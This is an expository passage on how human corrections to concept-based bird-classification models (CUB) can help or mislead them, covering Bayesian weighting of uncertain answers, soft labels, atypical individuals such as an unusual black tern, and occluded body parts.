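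A better approach is to treat a person's answer as evidence that could be wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated encoder assigns a probability of 0.02 to a bird having a yellow belly, and a person who is right 94% of the time says the belly is yellow. By Bayes' theorem, the odds rise by a factor of 0.94/0.06, or about 15.7, which brings the probability to 0.24, not 1. If the initial probability had been 0.5, the same answer would raise it to 0.94. Propagating these probabilities would limit the damage from an unlikely answer. The calculation assumes that the person and the encoder make independent mistakes, which may not be true if the same patch of sunlight misleads both.

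People can also say how sure they are. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), by Collins, Barker and colleagues, studies how existing concept-based models handle uncertain corrections. It uses two datasets: UMNIST, which adds controlled, simulated uncertainty to handwritten digits, and CUB-S, which contains new annotations of CUB in which people gave soft labels instead of a plain yes or no. Collins and colleagues conclude that training on uncertain concept labels may help models deal with uncertain corrections. This conclusion does not cover how uncertainty should spread to correlated concepts.

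### True answers that contradict the dataset

An accurate correction can also make the prediction worse. CUB labels every black tern as having black underparts, so a person who correctly reports white underparts on an unusual black tern removes evidence for the right species. Propagating that correction could also lower the probabilities of a black belly and a black breast. Those lower probabilities may be accurate for this bird, but they would remove more evidence for the right species, because the head has learned that every black tern has both features.

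Standard experiments cannot detect this harm, because the simulated expert always gives the species-level answer. The conflict may be common, since Bader and colleagues found that annotations of individual photographs often disagree with the species-level labels.

Shin and colleagues raise concerns about the reliability and fairness of corrections under current practices. The black tern shows how the two are connected, because a correction procedure based on the majority works best for individuals that look typical of their class. In medicine, if a patient's disease does not produce its usual signs, a doctor who correctly reports that a sign is absent could push the model away from the right diagnosis.

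The most direct remedy is to label individual images, so that the head learns how much each class varies. This is expensive, and on CUB it would bring back the annotation noise that the majority vote removes.

Marking hidden body parts as absent causes a related problem that is easier to fix. Shin and colleagues found that it can increase the error. If a branch hides a yellow warbler's belly, "yellow belly: absent" is false evidence against the right species. A model that propagates corrections would also treat it as evidence against a yellow breast, even if the breast is in plain view. An interface can avoid this by letting users answer "can't tell" and leaving the encoder's estimate unchanged when they do.
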